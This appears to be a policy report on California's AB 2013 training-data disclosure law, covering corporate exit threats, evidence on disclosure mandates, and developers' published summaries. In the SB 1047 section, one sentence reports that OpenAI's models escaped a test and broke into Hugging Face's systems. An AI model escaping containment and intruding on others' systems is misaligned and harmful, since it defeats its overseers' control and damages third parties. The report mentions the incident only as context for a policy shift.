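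Fear of relocation can still weaken a disclosure bill before it passes, through Vogel and Kagan's political drag effect. California's free emissions allowances suggest how expensive such fear can be. Fowlie and Burtraw calculate that the state gave industrial plants about $1 billion worth of allowances in 2020 to discourage them from moving production. Yet they cite research by Fowlie and Reguant that found a low risk of leakage in several of the polluting industries.

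Resource shuffling is a closer parallel because a developer could similarly give Californians a different model with less sensitive training data. That would be harder than swapping electricity contracts, because users would soon notice if they had an older chatbot than people in Nevada, whereas electricity buyers cannot tell hydro power from coal power.

The GDPR results apply most directly, though probably more to small developers than to frontier ones. An app that earns $5,000 a year, 12% of it from California, has $600 at stake there, so a $1,000 legal bill is enough to make it leave. The hypothetical developer with a $1 billion profit has $120 million at stake, so the same bill would hardly matter. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so if any developers leave the state because of it, small companies that fine-tune someone else's model may be the first. AB 2013 also requires much less than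 the GDPR, which regulates how companies use data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The share of developers that leave should therefore be far below a third.

The evidence from websites is more encouraging for California on one point, since it suggests that any change AB 2013 caused in training data would also reach users elsewhere. But the GDPR's effect on websites lasted mainly where regulators monitored them, and AB 2013 has no regulator.

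## Records of digital and AI firms leaving or threatening to leave

Most developers who pulled apps from Google's store after the GDPR never explained why. Larger withdrawals are better documented because the company usually publishes its reasons. Those reasons may not be fully reliable, since a company that leaves often wants the rule changed.

### Crypto firms and New York's license

In June 2015 New York's financial regulator finalized the BitLicense, a license for companies that handle digital currency for New Yorkers. These companies had until 10 August to apply or leave, according to Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY*. The exchange Kraken left, saying the license cost more than the "market opportunity" of serving New Yorkers. Kraken's reason matches the theory section's condition for withdrawal, but it had less to lose than a typical exchange because it did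 not then let Americans trade in dollars. LocalBitcoins also left, complaining that only large companies could afford the license.

Coinsetter, a small exchange, applied for a BitLicense instead of leaving, although its head disliked the rule. He told Fortune (2015) that he had seriously considered not applying, but he did not want the legal risk and thought a license might reassure customers.

Press lists made departures over New York's BitLicense look more common than they were. WAMC's *New York State BitLicense triggers exodus of startups* (2015) names eleven companies that were leaving and four that were staying, which would put departures at 73%. Reason, a magazine that opposed the rule, counted 22 applications and 10 announced exits, so 31% of the companies whose choice was known had left or said they would. Even the lower figure leaves out firms that left quietly or ignored the rule,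 and it gives a hobbyist site the same weight as Coinbase, which stayed.

Kraken and ShapeShift were still out of New York nearly three years after leaving (Wieczner, 2018). Only four companies had obtained a license by then, so the regulator's slowness may have discouraged firms as much as the cost did. AB 2013 involves no such wait, because it requires no approval before a developer releases a model.

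### Age checks and blocked states

Adult websites have withdrawn from far more of the country. Louisiana was the first state to require them to verify visitors' ages, according to 404 Media's *Pornhub Is Now Blocked In Almost All of the U.S. South*. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, complied in Louisiana but blocked visitors from most other states that copied the law. PinkNews' *Pornhub is now blocked in these 17 US states* (2025) lists Texas, Florida and fifteen others, which together have more than a third of the US population, compared with about 12% for California.

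A company will sometimes give up a very large market. Aylo's experience in Louisiana helps explain why. The company said its traffic there fell by about 80% after it began checking ages, and many of the lost visitors probably went to sites that ignored the law. If traffic fell as much in another state, staying there would preserve only about a fifth of Aylo's business in that state, before the cost of the checks. A training-data summary would not drive users away like this, because they never have to look at it.

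Aylo challenged Texas' age-check requirement in court before leaving the state. It blocked users there in March 2024, about a week after a federal appeals court upheld the requirement, according to Axios' *Pornhub blocks access in Texas amid legal battle* (2024).

The blocks also serve as a lobbying campaign. In many states they direct visitors to contact their representatives, 404 Media reports, while the industry lobbies for age checks on phones and computers instead of on websites. But legislatures kept passing the laws. Missouri's law, the 25th, took effect in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Half of the US Now Requires You to Upload Your ID*. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, counted at least 27 by September 2026 in *State laws for adult content* (2026).

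On 22 August 2025, the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi, which has less than 1% of the US population. The Supreme Court had let the state enforce its age-assurance law for social media while a legal challenge continued. Bluesky explained in *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025) that its small team could not spare the resources to comply and that fines could reach $10,000 per user.

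Bluesky accepted some age checks. It already followed the United Kingdom's rules, which require checks only for certain content and features. That September it agreed to comply in South Dakota and Wyoming, according to EFF (2025), a digital-rights group. Mississippi went further by requiring Bluesky to check every user's age, get parental consent for minors, and keep a record of which users were children.

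Bluesky's block in Mississippi lasted 108 days. On 8 December, the company reopened to residents who could prove they were adults, although the law had not changed. It still refused to build the parental-consent system, so in effect it remained closed to the state's teenagers.

Bluesky and the online journal Dreamwidth withdrew from Mississippi, but larger companies stayed. Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults* found that Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X continued to operate there without adding the required checks. Meta said it was assessing its options during the court case, and the attorney general's office did not answer the newspaper's questions about enforcement. A list of withdrawals would therefore leave out how the largest platforms responded.

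Uncertainty about what Mississippi's age-verification law required may have helped push small companies out of the state. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reports that it was unclear which age-check technologies would protect a company from enforcement, a serious problem for a small firm facing penalties of $10,000 per user. AB 2013 is also vague, but a developer risks little by posting a general summary, so it has much less reason to leave.

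### Companies that withheld one feature

A company can also drop only the part of its service that a rule affects, as Google did with its selfie feature in Illinois. In August 2023, after Canada's Parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to pay publishers for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users and kept everything else. Meta had said that links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it gave up little. The block was still in place two years later. Google also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

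Colorado's pay-disclosure law is closer to AB 2013 because it requires companies to publish information rather than change a product. Since January 2021, employers with staff in Colorado have had to list pay in job advertisements, including those for remote jobs that could be done from the state. Some employers opened remote jobs to applicants anywhere in the country except Colorado. This let them keep pay secret everywhere, and they lost few candidates because Colorado has less than 2% of the US population.

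Months later, in July 2021, Colorado's labor department announced that an employer with any staff in the state had to publish the pay for remote jobs even if it refused Colorado applicants. California, Washington and New York then passed similar pay-disclosure laws, and an employer that excluded applicants from all four states would rule out more than a fifth of the US population.

Some companies turned away job applicants in Colorado rather than publish information they considered sensitive, and AI developers might turn away customers in California for the same reason. But California has nearly seven times as many people as Colorado, and refusing paying customers costs a company more than refusing a few job applicants.

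Frontier developers have themselves withheld AI products, mostly in the European Union.

| Product | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Blocked Italy after an order from the country's privacy regulator | About four weeks in 2023 |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Left the EU out of a launch in 180 countries in May 2023 | About two months |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | Postponed its European launch in June 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts | About nine months |
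| Meta's Llama models that process images | Refused licenses to developers based in the EU from September 2024 | Still in force for the next generation in April 2025 |

These delays occurred even though the EU's market is several times larger than California's, so market size alone does not guarantee that a developer will release everything on time. But most of the delays were short, and the rules behind them were much more demanding than AB 2013.

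Companies can also blame regulation for delays that have other causes. Apple said in June 2024 that EU competition law would keep its AI features off European iPhones that year. It released them there the following spring, about five months after their American launch, in the same update that added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish. Many Europeans might have had to wait for the features in their own language anyway.

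The Italian case is the most relevant to AB 2013 because it concerned training data. Italy's regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data to train its models. To return, OpenAI published a notice explaining this to people in Europe and elsewhere, and gave Europeans a form for objecting. The regulator's threat to keep the product out of Italy thus led to a disclosure that anyone in the world could read.

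### What companies predicted about SB 1047

The best-known warnings that AI developers would leave California concerned SB 1047, which the legislature debated in 2024 alongside AB 2013. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, enforceable by the attorney general. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta predicted that the bill would deter innovation in the state. More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that its vague language could kill California's technology industry.

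In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave California. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California."

Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state. This answers the claim about legal incorporation but not Lofgren's point about withholding models. Founders might still have started new companies elsewhere because they thought California was hostile to them.

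Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the predictions that developers would leave California because of it were never tested, and the developers' presence there today does not refute them. He signed AB 2013 the same month, but its leading opponents had not mainly argued that companies would leave.

California passed a narrower safety law, SB 53, in 2025. OpenAI's tone had changed by August 2025, when it praised California as "home to the AI builders" and asked it to align its rules with emerging global standards (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, after its models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc,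 2026).

Neither request concerned training data, and a developer that favors safety rules may still guard its datasets closely. But the requests make OpenAI's 2024 warning look more like a bargaining position than a forecast. Threats have the same selection problem as exits. A company that expects to comply easily has little reason to write to a legislator, so letters about a pending bill overstate how many firms might leave.

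### Where the developers are in late 2026

Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California, and the other three frontier developers named in this report's opening still have their main AI offices there.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists San Francisco as its principal office and Delaware as its place of incorporation. The San Francisco address is a private mailbox, so it is weak evidence of where employees work. Large American companies routinely incorporate in Delaware, so Anthropic's doing so is no sign that it wanted to escape California's rules. The company completed its share sale in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, in the same week, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs.

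OpenAI also remains in San Francisco. When it converted its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, California's attorney general said he had secured its commitment to stay in the state. He had some leverage because he oversees charities in California, and a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, report that OpenAI employees' political giving aligned with that of Anthropic, a competitor that generally favors stricter AI rules. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that regulation would drive engineers away, though donors may not be typical of the staff.

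xAI is the most interesting case, because its owner has moved companies out of California and tied the decision to state law. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas, calling a new California law on schools and students' gender identity the final straw. That law had nothing to do with AI. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, gives Texas as both its headquarters and its place of incorporation.

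Much of the work stayed in California. SpaceX still has more than 6,000 employees in Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, and bought another six acres there in April 2026, according to *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX’s growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026). xAI is based in Palo Alto, where it has expanded to nearly 200,000 square feet since late 2025. SpaceX told investors that it keeps its AI researchers there "to attract and retain top AI research talent." So xAI was adding office space in California around the time AB 2013 took effect, even as it challenged the law in court.

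xAI's data centers are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, partly because land and power were available there. Locating data centers away from staff is probably common in the industry, since data centers need cheap electricity and researchers want to live near other employers. A developer can therefore train a model almost entirely outside California while its staff stay in the state.

These addresses do not prove that regulation had no effect on location. AB 2013 had been in force for less than a year, and a company can keep its address while hiring more people elsewhere. The addresses would also miss founders who chose Austin over San Francisco, because they never had a California office to close.

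### Which departures would end the duty

News stories often use "leaving California" for three different steps, and only one of them would release a developer from AB 2013.

| Step | Example | Effect on AB 2013 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the headquarters or staff | SpaceX's move to Starbase, Texas | None while Californians can use the system |
| Incorporating in another state | SpaceX in Texas, Anthropic in Delaware | None |
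| Withdrawing the product | Bluesky in Mississippi | Ends the duty for later releases |

No frontier developer is known to have withheld a model from Californians because of a state law. A developer could do so without giving a reason, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed, because many of the people who follow new models most closely live there. Smaller omissions are easier to miss. A company that left one feature out of its Californian service, or a small firm that decided not to offer its fine-tuned model in the state, might not announce it.

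A developer that withdrew would also have to decide how thoroughly to block people. Four of six Mississippi users interviewed by the Mississippi Free Press had used software that disguised their location to reach Bluesky during the block. AB 2013 does not specify whether a model still counts as available to Californians if they can reach it that way.

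## Measured effects of disclosure mandates

AB 2013 requires developers that stay in California to publish some information about their training data. The law is less than a year old, so the best evidence on whether disclosure changes a company's conduct comes from older laws. State rules on fracking chemicals are the closest match because they made companies describe formulas they considered trade secrets.

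### Fracking fluid as a secret recipe

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals into a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) reports that chemicals make up about 0.5% to 2% of the fluid. The typical job in 2022 used 16 million gallons of water, so even a small share can amount to thousands of pounds of a toxic substance. The mix also affects how much gas a well produces, so operators keep it secret.

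In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from the part of federal drinking-water law that would have made operators report what they inject. By 2015, 18 states had filled this gap by requiring operators to disclose the chemicals used in each new well, according to *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025). Each state's rule applies only to wells in that state, but an operator cannot avoid it by moving the shale elsewhere.

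| | State fracking rules | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit described | Each well | All the datasets together |
| Detail | Each chemical's name, identification number and concentration | A "high-level summary" on twelve topics |
| Trade secrets | Operator may withhold a chemical's name but usually still reports the amount | No exemption, but the developer chooses the level of detail |
| Place of publication | Mostly FracFocus, a shared online database | Each developer's website |
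| Deadline | Typically 30 to 120 days after drilling starts or the well is finished | Before public release |

The fracking forms also give each well's exact location and its operator's name.

### Cleaner water near the wells

Bonetti and colleagues tested whether these rules reduced pollution in rivers and streams. They combined records of 154,324 fracked wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019. The measurements covered bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are found in high concentrations in wastewater from fracked wells. Government agencies and research groups had taken the measurements for other purposes, so operators could not improve the results by filling in their forms differently.

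The states' rules took effect at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between watersheds with fracking and nearby ones without it. After disclosure became mandatory, concentrations of the four salts fell by 14% relative to other watersheds in the same part of the state, and by 9% relative to the closest ones. The change for bromide alone was not statistically significant.

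The 9% figure is probably too low. Some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream of fracking, so cleaner wells upstream would have made them cleaner too and hidden part of the effect. When the researchers used only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the estimated reduction rose to about 17%.

Several checks support the conclusion that disclosure caused the improvement:

- The decline began after the rules took effect, grew in the second year and then held steady.
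- Salt did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.
- Pollutants unrelated to fracking, such as phosphorus, showed no consistent change.
- Taking account of new state rules on wastewater and drilling made little difference.

Salt levels normally rise three to six months after drilling starts, when most of the wastewater reaches the surface. Under the disclosure rules, that increase was 22% smaller. Spills also became less common in the four states with suitable records. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from running wells more cleanly. The pollution was modest to begin with. Earlier work by the same researchers had found average salt levels well below toxic limits.

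The salts come from deep rock, so they would have reached the surface whatever chemicals an operator used. Operators seem to have handled their wastewater more carefully in response to disclosure, although the forms did not cover wastewater.

Bonetti and colleagues attribute this to public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more articles about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more frequent. Salt fell more in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in places where publicly traded companies owned a larger share of the wells. It fell further as FracFocus made its forms easier to find and analyze. These patterns support the explanation but don't prove it, because places with newspapers and active campaigners differ from others in many ways.

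Households also reacted. According to Chicago Booth, a study by Jiang and Xin found that bottled-water consumption rose by an average of 13% in fracking counties. The rise was largest where companies fully disclosed highly toxic chemicals and nearly as large where they claimed trade secrets. Residents may have assumed that a chemical was dangerous if a company withheld its name.

A training-data summary is much less useful to local campaigners than a fracking disclosure. Someone who learns that a company is fracking a mile away knows whose water is at risk and where to protest, but the phrase "publicly available data" does not identify anyone affected. The nearest equivalent would be a list of named sources, from which a publisher or a group of illustrators could learn that a developer had used their work.

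### What competitors learned from the forms

Operators had warned that disclosure would help their rivals. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it did in Pennsylvania.

Researchers usually cannot see what companies kept secret before a disclosure law, but they could in Pennsylvania because the state introduced its fracking rule in two steps. From February 2011, operators had to report their chemicals to the state, but competitors had little access to the reports. Visitors had to request an appointment weeks ahead and could read only about 25 documents a day, and electronic copies sometimes took 18 months or more to appear. In April 2012, the state began requiring operators to publish their chemicals on FracFocus, a public website. Fetter and colleagues obtained the earlier reports and had assistants type them up, which took about 1,800 hours.

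They then measured how similar the recipes of each pair of wells were. Let A be the share of the first well's chemicals, weighted by concentration, that the second well also used, and let B be the same share for the second well. The similarity score is

AB ÷ (A + B − AB).

Identical mixtures score 1 and mixtures with nothing in common score 0. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

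The 4,862 wells gave the researchers 11.8 million pairs to compare. Two operators' recipes were more alike when the earlier one was public before the second operator fractured its well. The result held after the researchers controlled for the date, the time between the wells and the distance between them.

Copying also seems to have increased production. Wells produced more gas when their recipes resembled the published recipes of productive rivals, but resemblance to recipes that were still hidden made no measurable difference. For an otherwise average well drilled by one operator, Hunt, the model predicts 403 thousand cubic feet of gas per foot in the first six months if its similarity to productive rivals' published wells is at the 25th percentile, and 520 thousand, or 29% more, if it is at the 75th. Some of this gap could have another cause, since an operator that starts studying its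 rivals' filings may also be improving other parts of its work.

Operators also experimented less. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as an experiment if its mixture did not fit any group of similar mixtures among the 1,000 most recent wells. Experiments fell from 6.6% of wells before the public rule to 3.8% afterwards. The operators that cut back included the most productive ones, whose experiments rivals copied most often.

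The evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence for copying because it comes from comparing one state before and after a single date. Companies might have experimented less anyway as they learned which mixtures worked. The study also does not estimate whether society lost more from the reduced experimentation than it gained from the spread of better recipes.

These findings give some support to the California committee staff's worry that competitors could piece together a developer's data from individually harmless facts. The loss from giving up secrecy (L in the theory section) was real for Pennsylvania's leading operators, even though they could still withhold some chemicals. But their rivals could look up each well's ingredients and concentrations and check how much gas it produced, whereas a page stating that a model was trained on licensed books and websites offers nothing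 so easy to copy.

The two studies also suggest that disclosing the commercially sensitive part of the forms did not directly make the water cleaner. Bonetti and colleagues found that water quality did not improve significantly more in the watersheds where operators changed the toxicity of their mixtures most than in others. A law that revealed the location, the operator and the hazards, but not the exact concentrations, might have achieved much of the benefit with less harm to innovation. Leaving out the chemicals altogether would have risked losing some of that benefit, because their toxicity helped draw reporters and protesters.

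### Withheld ingredients and missing forms

Companies used the trade-secret exemptions heavily. The share of FracFocus filings that withheld at least one chemical's identity rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, according to Underhill and colleagues. Most of these filings withheld only some of their entries, typically 10% to 25%. An earlier study by Konschnik and Dayalu, described by Harvard Law School, also found that companies withheld more over time.

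Bonetti and colleagues found cleaner water despite these gaps. The improvement was somewhat larger in states that made it harder to claim a trade secret, but the difference was not statistically significant. An incomplete disclosure can apparently still be useful if it names the company, the place, and most of the ingredients.

In *House Bill 22-1348* (2022), the Colorado General Assembly nevertheless declared that chemicals were "vastly underreported" on the state's forms because of trade-secret claims and because operators did not know what was in the products they bought. The new law made chemical manufacturers mainly responsible for disclosure. According to FracTracker Alliance (2025), an environmental group, they must name individual chemicals but can keep their formulas secret, much as food companies list ingredients without publishing recipes. A similar rule for AI might require developers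 to name their datasets but let them keep the proportions secret.

Many companies did not comply at first. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret In Colorado* (2025), a report by campaign groups, found disclosures for only 39% of wells (439 of 1,114) in May 2025. Twenty of the 31 operators had none on the state's website. Oldham's *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part Two* (2025) reports that compliance reached about 97% by September, after the campaign groups' report and warning letters to companies. It is hard to tell whether the publicity or the letters had more effect. According to a commentary in the Kiowa County Press, regulators still let companies conceal some of the chemicals they use, so the 97% figure may depend on a narrow reading of the law.

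The forms also exposed possible lawbreaking. Ten companies received notices alleging that they had used banned chemicals, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part One*. The forms could expose this because Colorado also banned certain chemicals. AB 2013 does not ban any kind of training data, so a developer's summary can reveal violations only of other laws, such as copyright law.

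### Breach notices, water reports and restaurant grades

Breach-notification laws spread from California to every state, which allows another comparison between states that adopted a law earlier and later. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

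The true effect could be larger. Residents of states without a law sometimes benefited from another state's, as with ChoicePoint, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups of states. The letters may also have prompted more victims to report thefts, which would hide some of the reduction. On the other hand, many thieves get personal information from stolen wallets or from people they know, and a breach law does little to prevent those thefts.

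For drinking water, how the information reached people seems to have mattered. From the late 1990s, Congress required utilities to give customers annual reports on contaminants and violations, and the larger utilities had to mail them. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 Massachusetts water systems between 1990 and 2003. It estimates that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Because the rule was federal, the study shows that disclosure can have an effect but doesn't show what a state can do alone.

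Massachusetts households could not easily switch to another water company, so the utilities probably feared complaints and political trouble more than lost sales. Disclosure can therefore work even when customers have no better product to choose, which is encouraging for AB 2013. But the water reports went to every customer's home and described specific violations, while AB 2013 lets a developer put a general description on a page that few of its users will visit.

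The best-known success story is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades of A, B or C in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Supporters of disclosure cited the health result for years.

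In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the claim that hygiene grades reduced food poisoning in Los Angeles. They used better hospital data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades appeared. As the outbreak faded, food poisoning fell in the same way in Los Angeles and in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The re-analysis leaves little reason to credit the grades with the drop in illness.

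The lack of a measurable effect on hospital admissions does not show that restaurants ignored the grades. Kitchens may have become cleaner without measurably reducing admissions, or inspectors may have become more generous once a point or two could decide whether a restaurant kept its A. Either way, a better score on the disclosed measure is weak evidence of a better result. The fracking study is more convincing because it measured water quality directly, and because watersheds with only conventional wells did not show the same improvement.

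### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer precedent in subject matter, since it makes companies publish information about AI. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or employees must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

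The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. That is below the 0.8 that US regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The law does not require the employer to stop using the tool or correct the result, but publishing the result could lead to a lawsuit under other laws.

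For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one, and 13 notices to candidates.

Some of these employers may not have used a covered tool, so that figure does not mean that 95% broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or carries more weight than any other factor. Employers decide whether this describes their hiring, and outsiders cannot see how a recruiter weighs a score. A company that expects an embarrassing result can therefore conclude that the law does not apply to it, with little risk that anyone will prove otherwise. The fines, which start at no more than $500 and rise to $1,500, are also small compared with the cost of a discrimination case.

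In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city agency had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because a rejected applicant usually can't know that software was involved unless the employer posts the notice.

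Developers have less room to deny that AB 2013 applies to them than employers have under Local Law 144, since anyone can see that a company offers a chatbot. But developers have more discretion over what they disclose, since Local Law 144 at least requires a calculated ratio for each group.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject disclosure mandates altogether because, they argue, such laws rest on an unrealistic picture of how people make decisions. Most people do not read the forms, many cannot understand them, and each new form competes for attention with all the others. Legislators keep passing these laws because disclosure appears to solve a problem at little public expense.

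There is plenty of evidence that disclosure mandates can fail to constrain companies. Shen and colleagues cite the 50 different disclosure forms in federal home lending, which overwhelm borrowers without stopping predatory loans. They also cite nutrition labels, a popular model for AI transparency. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped random checks. California's privacy policies likewise told visitors about data collection without limiting it.

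*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, draws on 18 disclosure policies to argue that disclosure works when the information changes what its users do, and the company then notices and responds as the law intended. Disclosure can fail at any step. Users may ignore the information or have no alternative, and companies may change the label instead of the product.

After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as a major allergen, companies listed it as an ingredient more often, because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for missing it. AB 2013 creates a similar incentive. A developer that is unsure whether its data includes personal information or copyrighted work can safely answer yes, but readers then learn almost nothing about how much there is or where it came from.

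The fracking studies support the conditional defense. Most residents probably never opened a FracFocus form, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict, but newspapers and campaigners used the information on their behalf. AB 2013 could work the same way, even if few chatbot users read the disclosures, provided the disclosures are specific enough for journalists, researchers and copyright lawyers to use.

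Four conditions recur in these cases. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each mandate meets them.

| Mandate | Standard format | Users who can act | Enforcer | What the firm fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking chemicals | Yes | Residents, reporters, campaigners | State regulators | Protests and stricter rules |
| Breach notices | Partly | People who can protect their accounts | Mostly state attorneys general | Lost trust and lawsuits |
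| Mailed water reports | Largely | Customers and local officials | State and federal regulators | Complaints and political pressure |
| Local Law 144 | Partly | Applicants, but few know about the tool | A city agency that relied on complaints | Discrimination lawsuits |
| AB 2013 | No | Copyright owners, researchers, reporters | None designated | Lawsuits and copying by rivals |

Fear of how people will react to a disclosure can lead a firm to improve its conduct or to disclose less. Fracking operators could not easily hide a well, so those worried about protests had a reason to prevent spills. Employers in New York could respond to the threat of a lawsuit by posting nothing. Frontier developers have much to fear from copyright owners, but under AB 2013 writing a vaguer disclosure is easier than changing the training data.

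California would need more than a regulator to fix this. Colorado's regulator could count the missing forms because the state had specified what each one must contain, but California has not specified what a "high-level summary" must include.

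## What AI developers have published about their training data

California's law does not define "high-level summary", so each developer has decided how much to reveal. The legislature restated this part of the law in a 2025 housekeeping bill (reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*) but again left the phrase undefined. Several of the same companies have since filled in the EU's standard form, and copyright lawsuits have exposed details that were not disclosed under either law. The EU forms and the lawsuits both help in judging how much the California filings reveal.

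### The California filings

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Meta's page also covers all its generative AI and is more than three times as long. It does not mention AB 2013, but its headings present the twelve statutory topics as plain questions. Inflection AI, a much smaller developer, gives twelve numbered answers about its language models in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025).

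Anthropic's filing covers its Claude models together. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston severely criticizes the filing but finds it longer and in many ways more detailed than OpenAI's and xAI's. The Anthropic entries below are based on his account and Goodwin's.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | Web crawling, third-party providers, users, human evaluators | Public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, use of its AI features | Public, licensed and proprietary data |
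| Purpose | To understand language and the world | A general explanation | Breadth, relevance, improvement of features | To combine emotional and raw intelligence |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | "Trillions of tokens" | 4 to 5 petabytes |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety tests | Text, images, audio, video, with examples of labels | Mostly text, some voice recordings, with examples of labels |
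| Copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be protected | Some may be protected | Depends on the data and the law | Some may be protected |
| Bought or licensed | Obtained through partners | Some, through commercial deals | Some | Some licensed |
| Personal information | May include it | "Incidentally" present | May include it | May include it incidentally |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include it | May include it | May include it | Not knowingly, but may include it |
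| Cleaning | Yes, by "a variety of techniques" | Yes, including tools that obscure sensitive data | Yes, including removal of duplicates | Yes, in five listed ways |
| Period of collection | About 2018 to now | Varies by model, and continues | Continuous, no start date | 2022 to now |
| First use | 2021 | No date | No date | 2022 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with purposes | Yes, with purposes |

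The law requires developers to say whether their data includes protected works, personal information and aggregate consumer information. Nearly all the companies answered with some form of "may". Only Anthropic's statement about personal information comes close to a plain yes. Anthropic also wrote that its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present". Johnston points out that anyone could have written that without looking at the data.

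Some of the figures are also less useful than they look. Johnston thinks Anthropic's "billions of tokens" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, and notes that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is 15,000 times a billion, which supports the lower end of his range. Six orders of magnitude would mean a quadrillion tokens, which seems too many. But unless Anthropic used far less data than Meta, "billions" is a poor answer even to a question that allows general ranges.

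Inflection AI's figure of 4 to 5 petabytes sounds more exact, but it measures storage, and the law requires developers to disclose the number of data points. The figure also probably includes voice recordings, or raw files that the company later filtered out. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and a token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would fill about 0.06 petabytes. Inflection AI is unlikely to have trained on more than 60 times as much text as Meta.

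Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation for when it collected training data. Johnston found neither the collection period nor a date of first use in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, but it released GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date presumably applies only to the systems that AB 2013 covers.

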